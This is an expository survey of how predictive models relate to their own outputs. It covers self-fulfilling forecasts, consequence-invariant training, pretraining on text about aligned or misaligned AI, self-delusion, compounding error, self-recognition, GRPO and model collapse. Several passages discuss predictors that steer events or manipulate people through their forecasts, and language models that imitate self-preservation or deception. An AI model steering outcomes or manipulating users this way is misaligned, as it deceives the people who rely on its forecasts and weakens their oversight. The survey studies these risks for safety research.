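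John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that a predictor would not by default look for forecasts that would still be true once published. A learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself as it would in any other data. Its picture of the world might include a machine called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that machine like everything else. Maxwell contrasted this with a stock analyst who realises that publishing a forecast would make it false, and who therefore looks for one that publication would not make false. That search is an extra step that plain prediction does not include. The machine also could not use its answer as evidence while still working it out. If it tried to simulate itself, the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on without end.

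In a comment on Maxwell's post, Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models. A predictor whose data contain enough information about it will need some model of itself. It would then hold the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its model of the world, and a simpler network would use the same machinery for both. Maxwell replied that a file-compression program is not especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that he meant the simplicity of the network, whose prediction machinery is itself learned, rather than the simplicity of the data, but the two did not reach agreement.

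Another commenter, Bunthut, described how a predictor could avoid the endless simulation. It could hold a crude belief about itself, such as "this machine makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips". To predict its own next output, it would work out which forecast fits that description, and giving that forecast would make the belief true. Self-reference therefore doesn't require a complete self-simulation. But the example assumes that the predictor already holds this belief, and there is no particular reason why training on a fixed corpus would produce it.

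Hubinger and Bunthut were mostly discussing representational separation, or whether a predictor can have a hypothesis that contains itself. The debate made more progress on the causal question, whether predictions affect the data they are scored on, which Lukas Finnveden raised. He suggested that Maxwell was imagining training on questions whose answers are already settled, while he himself was imagining a machine that forecasts real-world events and trains on the outcomes. Finnveden agreed that training on settled data would produce something "pretty dualistic". In the second setting, predictors that exploit their influence would have lower losses, so training would select them. Maxwell replied that this sounded more like reinforcement learning and was not the design he had in mind.

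Finnveden's claim about the second setting depends on the update rule. He had in mind an algorithm that changes its parameters at random, with larger changes when it does badly. Such an algorithm would tend to stay where the loss is low, which in the concert example means near 0.84 or 0.16. Finnveden expected it to search for fixed points, but the fixed point in that example is 0.5. Gradient descent on observed outcomes treats each outcome as given and moves toward 0.5. Live data therefore remove the guarantee that training cannot reward influence, but they are not enough to make it do so.

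Demski added that self-fulfilling forecasts can emerge without anything rewarding them. He imagined someone who often asks the machine what they are going to do and then tends to do what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its forecasts become even better suggestions. Vanessa Kosoy gave a precise version in which event A happens 99 percent of the time when the machine predicts A, and event B happens every time it predicts B. The machine estimates how often each event occurs, as if its predictions had no effect, and picks its next prediction at random with those probabilities. Each round of learning reduces the share of A by about 1 percent, so in the long run the machine predicts only B, and only B happens. Its probabilities end up perfectly accurate, but its predictions have changed which events occur.

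A predictor could also manipulate people through an error of reasoning. Suppose developers ask a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about whatever it names. The system assigns a high probability to material X, but it has also learned that articles on X tend to be confusing, and it assigns a low probability to confusing text. The correct inference is that a confusing article is probably coming. If the system instead lowers its probability for X, it has chosen its answer partly for the effect on which articles it will be trained on.

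Gradient descent does not encourage this mistake as a strategy. In pretraining, the predictor always continues from the true text, so making a worse prediction now never makes a later one easier. Where the corpus contains similar chains of cause and effect, reasoning backwards in this way would also tend to raise the loss. But a fixed corpus has no examples of the predictor's own answers changing what it reads next, so training doesn't directly correct the mistake in that setting. For the same reason, training doesn't directly shape how the predictor chooses between several forecasts that would each come true if made. Training on a fixed corpus gives no reason to expect systematic steering, but it does not determine how the predictor will behave when its forecasts have effects.

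### Consequence-invariant training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to base a safety argument on the absence of a reward for influence. Their proposed Scientist AI would estimate the probability that statements about the world are true. Its training would be consequence-invariant, meaning that the objective, the parameter updates and the choice of which version to keep may depend only on a fixed dataset and on prior probabilities set in advance. Developers may not reward or select a predictor because of what happens, or what they expect to happen, when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning toward outcomes in the world. It also rules out choosing between versions by their error after deployment, which resembles the outer selection that Krueger and colleagues tested.

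The predictor may still learn about the consequences of publishing its forecasts. Developers can ask it how likely a bank run would be if it published a forecast of 10 percent, and it should treat the publication as an action that changes the future but is no evidence about the past. A separate program, with explicit rules that people can inspect, decides what to release. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the program chooses one, for instance the one with the lowest predicted risk. It also withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

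Bengio and colleagues state the requirement mathematically, using symmetries. They consider every way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if none of these relabellings changes how it scores and updates predictors. A training process that favoured one of two equally probable futures would fail, because swapping the two would change which one it favoured.

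In one example from Bengio and colleagues, a marker moves left or right along a line of whole numbers, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast (within limits). A predictor could therefore steer the marker through its forecasts. The symmetry swaps left and right, so a predictor with this symmetry must push equally hard in opposite directions at mirror-image positions. It can drive the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image, but it cannot drive it to +5 from both sides. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries a problem has. They ask for the symmetry in the training process, not in every predictor it produces, because an imperfect predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

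The safety argument concerns those imperfect predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with the release checks in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm above a chosen threshold. They sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss and prove that at every step of training

Pr(dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at random initialisation. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band at initialisation, and training multiplies that share by no more than 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

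The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that a finite C_bad exists, without specifying its size. The argument therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that C_bad and R_shell are both small. R_shell is thought to be small because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do severe damage only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1 percent chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The calculation is a weak guide to real networks, in which one learned habit, such as underrating harms that build up slowly, could cause thousands of related errors at once.

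For C_bad, the reason is consequence-invariance. Training never receives a signal about consequences, so it could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if some feature it rewards happened to correlate with danger. This argument is plausible, but Bengio and colleagues do not prove that such coincidences are rare. Neither number can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but they could not prove that it is right.

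The argument also assumes that the ideal predictor, the one with the lowest possible loss, would be safe to use with the release checks in place. It does not cover misuse, harm from honest errors, or datasets that someone has designed to cause trouble. Bengio and colleagues have not shown exactly how the symmetry condition relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

Pretraining on a fixed corpus already satisfies the plain rule, provided that developers choose between versions by their loss on other fixed text. Bengio and colleagues still don't consider an ordinary language model safe, because imitating human writing plausibly means imitating human drives, including self-preservation. They therefore propose labelling most text as something a particular person said, and training the predictor to estimate separately whether it is true, but they have not yet specified an algorithm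 for the labelling. Their concern is serious for any argument that relies on causal separation alone, because a network can learn to continue text as a manipulative person would, without ever being rewarded for manipulation, if the corpus contains enough writing by manipulative people.

### The loop between model generations

Consequence-invariant training allows a later dataset to include observations of what happened after an earlier predictor was deployed. Developers of language models do something similar, without the labels, when a new corpus includes text from earlier models. The sequence of runs then resembles the newspaper's retraining, with one generation of models per round. The gradient in each run has no term for the model's effect on the next run's corpus, so gradient descent does not reward a model for influencing its successors.

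Selection between generations could provide such a reward if developers kept the methods whose models had made later text easier to predict. But competing developers draw on the same web, so they would share most of the benefit. This sharing weakens the selection, much as context swapping does.

Feedback from a model's outputs to its training data can change models even without any reward. Repeated training on model-written text can make outputs less varied, an effect known as model collapse. Text about AI could also be self-fulfilling. If people write that AI systems deceive their users, a model trained on that writing might learn that AI systems behave this way and do the same, which would give people more examples to write about.

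Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the material about AI. The first version had ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or malevolent non-human minds, using a list of terms that flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data. The other two had ordinary text plus about 1 percent of documents written by other language models, such as news stories, research papers and film plots. In these documents an AI faced a high-stakes choice, and it behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

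Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. One set of questions had matching artificial documents in the training data and the other did not. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
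|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Random choices would give 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 is weak evidence that the model had learned to behave badly, and the rise did not appear on the other questions. The drop to 9 and 6 percent is much clearer, and it lasted through fine-tuning and further training on pairs of preferred and less preferred responses. After that training, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model that had read about misaligned AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, which is hard to explain as a simple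 self-fulfilling prophecy.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a follow-up experiment on a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

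On the multiple-choice questions from the first study, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. That order did not hold on tests closer to real use. In conversations, both models trained on text about AI behaved as well as the third or better, and on one test the model trained on text about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on text about aligned AI. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

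Text about AI can therefore shift a model's answers to questions that resemble the text, but it is uncertain how much of the shift persists after reinforcement learning or extends to other kinds of behaviour. OpenAI used about 340 million tokens of these documents, roughly a sixteenth of the amount in the first study, and added them only after pretraining, so adding more of them or adding them earlier might have had a more lasting effect.

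## What a predictor infers from its own outputs

After training, a language model's parameters stay fixed, but each token it samples becomes part of the context for its next prediction. In pretraining, someone else wrote every token in the context, so each one could be evidence of what its writer knew. A base model treats its own sampled tokens as the same kind of evidence, although it chose them without having the writer's knowledge.

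### The prize and the frog

The model can then treat its own output as evidence about hidden facts of the world, an error that *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses and calls self-delusion. The paper's simplest example is a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and each arrangement is equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records of the game list which box was opened and what it contained, but not what the expert knew.

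A model trained on these records learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. Both are true, and nobody could predict the expert better from the records alone. But if the model plays the game itself, it picks box 1 with probability 0.5, as the expert would, and then predicts a prize with probability 1, because in the records a prize always followed the choice of box 1. The right probability is 0.5, since the model picked the box at random.

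Write θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box opened. Conditioning on the action means applying Bayes' rule to it as to any other piece of data:

P(θ | a) = P(θ) · P(a | θ) / Σ P(θ′) · P(a | θ′),

with the sum running over both boxes. If a is box 1, the numerator is 0.5 · 1 for θ = 1 and 0.5 · 0 for θ = 2, so the posterior probability that the prize is in box 1 is 1.

The mistake lies in the factor P(a | θ), which describes the choices of someone who knows θ. The model chose by a rule Q(a) that does not depend on θ, so Q(a) belongs in its place. Ortega and colleagues call an action of this kind an intervention and write it do(a). The posterior is then

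P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) · Q(a) / Σ P(θ′) · Q(a) = P(θ).

Q(a) cancels, and the probability stays at 0.5. Once the box is open, its contents o are real evidence, and up to a constant the two posteriors are

- conditioning: P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a),
- intervening: P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), which the second omits. If the model opens box 1 and finds the frog, the second formula correctly puts the prize in box 2. The first gives zero for both boxes, because the expert never finds a frog. A reasoner can learn about what it doesn't already know from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

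AIXI does not make this mistake, because its hypotheses take its actions as given and have no factor P(a | θ) to include by accident. Theories in which the reasoner also predicts its own actions, such as Ortega's universal theory of 2026 and joint AIXI, do not automatically avoid it.

Conditioning and intervening agree when nothing relevant is hidden, because if the model can see θ, its own choice adds no information about θ under either formula. The two formulas nearly agree if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. Conditioning would also be correct in a different game, where opening a box made the prize appear in it. The records could look the same in both games, so choosing the right formula requires knowledge of causes that isn't in the records.

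Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An expert plays the best one 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. In 20 rounds, two of three imitators that conditioned on their own plays settled on a wrong machine. One of them played the same bad machine 19 times, although it paid out only five times. Three other imitators treated their plays as interventions, and all three mostly played the best machine in the last five rounds.

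The imitator is this stubborn because it conditions on its own plays. Each play of a machine multiplies by 6 (0.6/0.1) the odds that the machine is better than any given rival. A play that pays nothing should divide those odds by 3, but combined with the factor of 6 it doubles them, so the imitator becomes more confident in a machine even when it loses money on it.

### When self-delusion matters for text

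In text, the hidden variable is whatever the writer knew or intended. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that is asked about a research paper whose author it can't identify, and guesses "Maxwell". In its training data, people who named an author usually had a reason to, so the model then treats Maxwell's authorship as likely and elaborates on it in later sentences.

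A model can, however, be right to condition on its own tokens. If it samples each token with the correct probability given the earlier ones, it produces whole passages as often as they occur in the corpus. A model that writes both the choice and the outcome in the box game will produce "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize" equally often, matching the expert's records. Likewise, if a model names the murderer in the first sentence of a story, it should keep to that name. The error occurs when something outside the model determines the outcome, such as a real box, a user's reply or the true author of the paper.

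A larger model or more of the same data would not remove the error, because the model's predictions of the expert are already correct. Ortega and colleagues instead propose changing the training, using a method they call counterfactual teaching. The model predicts the expert's next action, then samples its own action, which is added to its history. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what they would have done, and the model is trained by log-loss on its prediction of that action. The model also learns to predict the environment's responses to its own actions, by ordinary log-loss. Because the model's own actions carry no information about θ during this training, treating them as evidence raises the loss.

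This method needs an expert available to consult. If only old records exist, the model may choose box 2 where the record says box 1, and the rest of that record no longer applies. Switching to another record that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because θ may be different there. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of learning from records alone. They also point out that a model in conversation can't determine in advance which words will be its own, so it would have to learn each word in two forms, one as evidence and one as intervention.

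Douglas and colleagues retrained a model on its own attempts, labelled with their real outcomes. They tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were always the same and five were random, but the experts in the training data knew the whole code. A small transformer trained on the experts' attempts learned the fixed positions, and also learned to predict that the lock would open, as it always had for the experts. After fine-tuning on the model's own attempts, the mismatch between its forecast of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, going from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. The retraining corrected what the model inferred from its actions but did not reveal the random positions.

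A predictor can also be wrong about its own future actions. In another game from Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Among random players, two thirds of the winners began with a heart. A model trained on random games and asked to continue as a winner would therefore begin with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it began with a diamond, it would choose two more and always win. The model makes its first choice as if a random player would make the other two.

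If the model retrains repeatedly on its own winning games, the chance of an opening diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, approaching 1. Douglas and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to an optimal policy if the game has finitely many states, actions and turns, with a single win-or-lose reward at the end, and the starting policy tries every action.

### Compounding error

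A model can also make mistakes in its own outputs when nothing is hidden, because it is imperfect. One small mistake may lead to a situation that never came up in training, where further mistakes are more likely. Researchers first studied this in imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters, its expected number of mistakes over T steps of acting on its own can be as large as T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the policy has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake can lead to mistakes on up to T steps.

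Suppose ε is 0.001 and T is 100. The policy would make 0.1 mistakes on average in the expert's situations. If its first mistake puts it off course for good, it makes about 5 on average, and the bound allows up to 10. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), gathers data in the situations that the learner reaches. A first policy learns from the expert's runs. That policy then acts, and the expert says what they would have done in each situation it reached. Those answers join the dataset, a new policy learns from the whole set, and the cycle repeats. DAgger gives up part of the causal separation of a fixed corpus, because the learner's actions now determine which situations appear in its data, but the expert still supplies every correct answer.

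DAgger's guarantee limits the extra cost to about uTε, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the combined data and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

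DAgger resembles counterfactual teaching, since in both, an expert says what to do after the learner has acted. But Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion remains even if the learner predicts the expert perfectly.

The quadratic bound would seem to be bad news for language models, which generate thousands of tokens after learning from other people's text. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that imitation by log-loss can avoid the penalty for long runs. They assume that the class of policies under consideration contains the expert's policy, that the total reward for a run is at most R, and that the size of the class does not grow with the length of the run. The last condition is plausible if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer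 does. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall in expected reward is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies in the class. The length of the run does not appear. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the length and the bound grows in proportion to it, but not with its square.

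The proof uses whole runs instead of single steps. The total log-loss on a demonstration is the negative log of the probability that the imitator would take all of the expert's actions, so a low loss limits the chance that it ever departs from them. Until the first departure, the imitator and the expert are in the same situations, so the chance of a departure is the same whether measured on the expert's runs or the imitator's. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most R.

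Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of consulting the expert during training can do better across all such problems. In their experiments, the imitator did not perform worse on longer runs with a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It did perform worse on longer runs of a task that involved closing open brackets, apparently because longer strings required a more complex expert.

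Ordinary text does not fully meet these conditions. People write different things in the same situation, and for experts who vary like this, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length when there is reward at every step. A network may also be unable to represent the process that produced its corpus, and the bound then depends on length again under one common measure of the misfit. The result also does not address self-delusion, because it assumes that expert and imitator see the same situation, which is not true in the box game.

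### Models that read their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for compounding error with a deliberately easy task. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

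To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model correctly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the whole history was correct, so length alone reduces accuracy, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they also made more mistakes when the history contained errors.

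This result may be a case of self-delusion, with the writer's carelessness as the hidden variable. In human text, a page of wrong sums is good evidence that the next sum will be wrong. A model that continues the page accordingly makes its own prediction come true. But the experiment didn't distinguish inference about the writer from a general tendency to continue patterns, or compare the model's errors with identical errors attributed to someone else.

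The Qwen3 reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering, did not show this effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have shifted these models from continuing the context to succeeding at the task. A simpler explanation they offer is that the models' earlier thinking was missing from the context and their new thinking did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history from non-reasoning models also reduced the effect, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning itself eliminated it.

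Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) test more directly how models condition on their own output in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then asked again. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". In one version, the second prompt contained no other new information, so seeing the answer should not have changed the model's confidence in it.

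The confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, was almost perfectly calibrated when its answer was hidden, but too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the answer was visible. Conditioning predicts this increase, because the visible choice serves as further evidence for the answer. Simple copying doesn't explain the result, since on an easy question about even numbers the model usually dropped a wrong answer that the experimenters had shown in place of its own. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, also tended to stick with answers it could see, so such training does not reliably remove this tendency.

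Models also treat the same error differently depending on whose turn contains it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) put identical mistakes, some as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, in either the user's message or the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning corrected far fewer of the mistakes in their own replies, with an average relative drop of 64.5 percent in correct final answers. With that drop, a model that recovered from 80 percent of errors in the user's message would recover from about 28 percent of errors in its own reply.

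These models evidently distinguish their own turns from a user's, which makes them less critical of their own text. Tsui attributes this to fine-tuning data, in which assistants rarely correct themselves. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of self-correction reduced this gap in error correction by 76 percent, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89 percent without any training. The gap matters less for mistakes that models make unprompted, because the models caught only 4 to 11 percent of those even when Tsui presented them as the user's.

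### Recognising one's own text

A model must be able to tell which past tokens are its own before it can treat them as interventions. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found signs of this ability. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model's next-token probabilities had lower entropy (greater confidence) on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (natural-log units of entropy) in models with about 70 billion.

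G. and Lindsey followed the effect through the training of OLMo-3 32B, an open model. The base model showed no difference between its own text and others'. Supervised fine-tuning produced a difference, but only when the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning then made it modestly larger. The effect appeared before the model had trained on its own samples, so on-policy training is not necessary for this kind of recognition.

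Part of the explanation is that the network represents how surprising the latest token was. A model's own samples tend to have low surprise, and when G. and Lindsey raised or lowered this signal, the entropy of the output rose or fell with it. Lower entropy does not show that a model avoids self-delusion, because the deluded gamblers also became more confident after their own choices. To show that a model treats its text as an intervention, an experiment would have to measure what the model infers about a hidden fact.

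Some models can also report when a response contains text they did not write. G. and Lindsey asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, but inserted "Haggis is" at the start of its reply. The model could report the insertion. They then replaced the model's stored representation of the request with one taken from a request to describe haggis. For four of the five topics tested this way, the probability of reporting an insertion fell below 1 percent, and for the fifth it fell to 16 percent. The model was evidently comparing the reply with an intention it had formed while reading the prompt, a check that did not use the surprise signal.

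*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. When researchers inserted the word "bread" into its reply, the model called it an accident. When they also inserted a representation of bread into its earlier internal activity, it accepted the word as intended. Both experiments show that a model can use information about its own earlier state to judge authorship, but that this judgement is easy to manipulate.

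Detection is less reliable in other settings. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) reports that earlier studies found only modest detection of altered reasoning, and warns that models tend to say yes when asked whether they noticed tampering. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) instead asks models to answer "me" or "not me", and one version of its question never mentions insertion. G. and Lindsey used short, simple prompts, and they do not know how recognition works when a model acts as an agent and its own words alternate with documents and the output of other programs.

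Models can also learn to predict what they would write. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer questions about their own hypothetical responses, such as what the second character would be. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although both were trained on the same facts about Llama's behaviour. This is evidence against complete representational separation, because Llama used information about itself that GPT-4o could not extract from the same examples. The ability did not extend to long outputs such as stories, and it depended on training with about 30,000 examples of the model's own behaviour. Without that training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

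## How on-policy reinforcement learning turns samples into training data

On-policy reinforcement learning updates a model's parameters using text the model generated, so each update also changes the model that generates the next batch of training text. A model that only processes its own text as input may make wrong inferences from it, but its parameters stay the same.

### One step of GRPO

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular on-policy reinforcement learning method, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). At each step, the training program draws a question, the current model writes a group of complete solutions to it, and a reward function scores each one.

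Suppose the group has eight solutions, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation. The result, called the solution's advantage, is 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one.

The program next adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right solutions more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. In the basic version, every token in a solution has the same advantage, so training also reinforces a mistaken step if the solution still reaches the right answer. The program then discards the solutions, and the updated model writes new ones for the next questions. DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions, sampled 64 solutions to each and made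 one update per batch.

Other developers make several updates on each batch to save sampling time. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes, the policy being trained then differs from the older one that generated the solutions. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled, and it limits how much that ratio can affect the update. With a limit of 20 percent, GRPO stops reinforcing a token in a correct solution once the token is 20 percent more likely than when the model sampled it.

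If all the solutions in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even if every solution was wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant called DAPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The list of questions is fixed in advance, but the model's current ability determines which of them affect its parameters.

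### The policy gradient

Write x for a complete response to a question, p_θ(x) for the probability that the model gives it, and R(x) for its reward. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(x) · R(x),

with the sum running over all responses. The reward for a given response does not depend on the parameters, so only p_θ(x) changes with θ. Since ∇log p_θ(x) equals ∇p_θ(x)/p_θ(x), the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σ ∇p_θ(x) · R(x) = Σ p_θ(x) · R(x) · ∇log p_θ(x).

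This is the policy gradient. The last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so the program can estimate it from samples. The program needs only the number R(x) for each sample, regardless of how that number is produced.

Pretraining moves the parameters in the direction

−∇L(θ) = Σ D(x) · ∇log p_θ(x).

Both sums contain the same vector, ∇log p_θ(x), which is the change in the parameters that most rapidly raises the log-probability of text x. Pretraining takes x from the corpus and gives every passage a weight of 1, while reinforcement learning samples x from the model and weights it by R(x).

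The two gradients look alike, but they have different sources. The gradient on a fixed corpus comes from how the parameters change the score, −log p_θ(x), of the same data. In reinforcement learning, the score of each response is fixed, so the policy gradient comes from how the parameters change the data. This effect is zero on a fixed corpus, but it is the entire gradient for a policy trained on reward alone. A newspaper that shades its forecasts to make concerts more predictable corresponds to a gradient with both terms.

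### Log-loss on the model's own samples

Suppose the program samples text from the current model and trains on it by ordinary log-loss, with no reward and no filter. The expected update is

Σ p_θ(x) · ∇log p_θ(x) = Σ ∇p_θ(x) = ∇ Σ p_θ(x) = ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. For example, take a network that gives a 1 with probability 0.7. It samples a 1 in 70 percent of cases, and each 1 pushes its logit (the parameter that sets this probability) up by 0.3. In the other 30 percent of cases it samples a 0, which pushes the logit down by 0.7. The average push is 0.7 · 0.3 − 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.

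On a fixed corpus, the expected gradient of the prediction loss is zero only where no small change to the network's parameters would reduce that loss. On the model's own fresh samples, the expected gradient is zero at every setting of the parameters, however bad the model is. If a model tends to write that Paris is in Italy, its samples will repeat the error, and training it to predict those samples will not correct the error on average. In on-policy training, the expected update comes entirely from differences in reward.

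The identity holds for a log-loss that treats the sampled text as fixed. A training rule that also accounted for how the parameters affect the samples, as in performative optimality, would push the model toward producing more predictable text.

GRPO can subtract the group's average reward because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. A well-chosen constant also makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the expected gradient, because it gives some questions more weight than others.

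### Model collapse

Even when the expected update is zero, training on a finite batch still changes the parameters. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.2 and answer B a probability of 0.8. A second model learns the frequencies in 100 samples from the first, a third learns the frequencies in 100 samples from the second, and so on. If the first batch happens to contain 24 As, the second model gives A a probability of 0.24, and later batches have no tendency to return it to 0.2. Eventually a batch contains only one of the answers, and every later model gives the other a probability of zero.

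Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this effect widely known as model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They show that in a setting like this one, only one outcome ever remains at the end, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. A would remain in 20 percent of runs and B in 80 percent. Variety declines gradually. With 100 samples per generation, the expected value of p(1 − p), which measures how mixed the answers are, falls by 1 percent per generation and halves in about 69 generations. Rare outcomes usually disappear first, since any outcome with a probability below 1 in 100 appears less than once per batch on average.

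Averaging over many runs hides this process, because the average probability of A stays at 0.2 even though it ends at 0 or 1 in every run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore argues that researchers should study single runs, since developers of large models cannot afford to average over many.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue each passage, fine-tuned the next model on those continuations and repeated the cycle. Later models predicted the real text less well. These models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that the first model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly.

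The models' use of beam search weakens this evidence about on-policy training. Beam search looks for high-probability text, so the samples did not follow the models' own probabilities and the expected update was not zero. Part of the narrowing may have come from the search. The loss of quality was also limited. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later models' perplexity (a measure of average log-loss) levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. The paper also examines 28 papers and finds eight definitions of model collapse, ranging from any increase in loss to the complete disappearance of variety.

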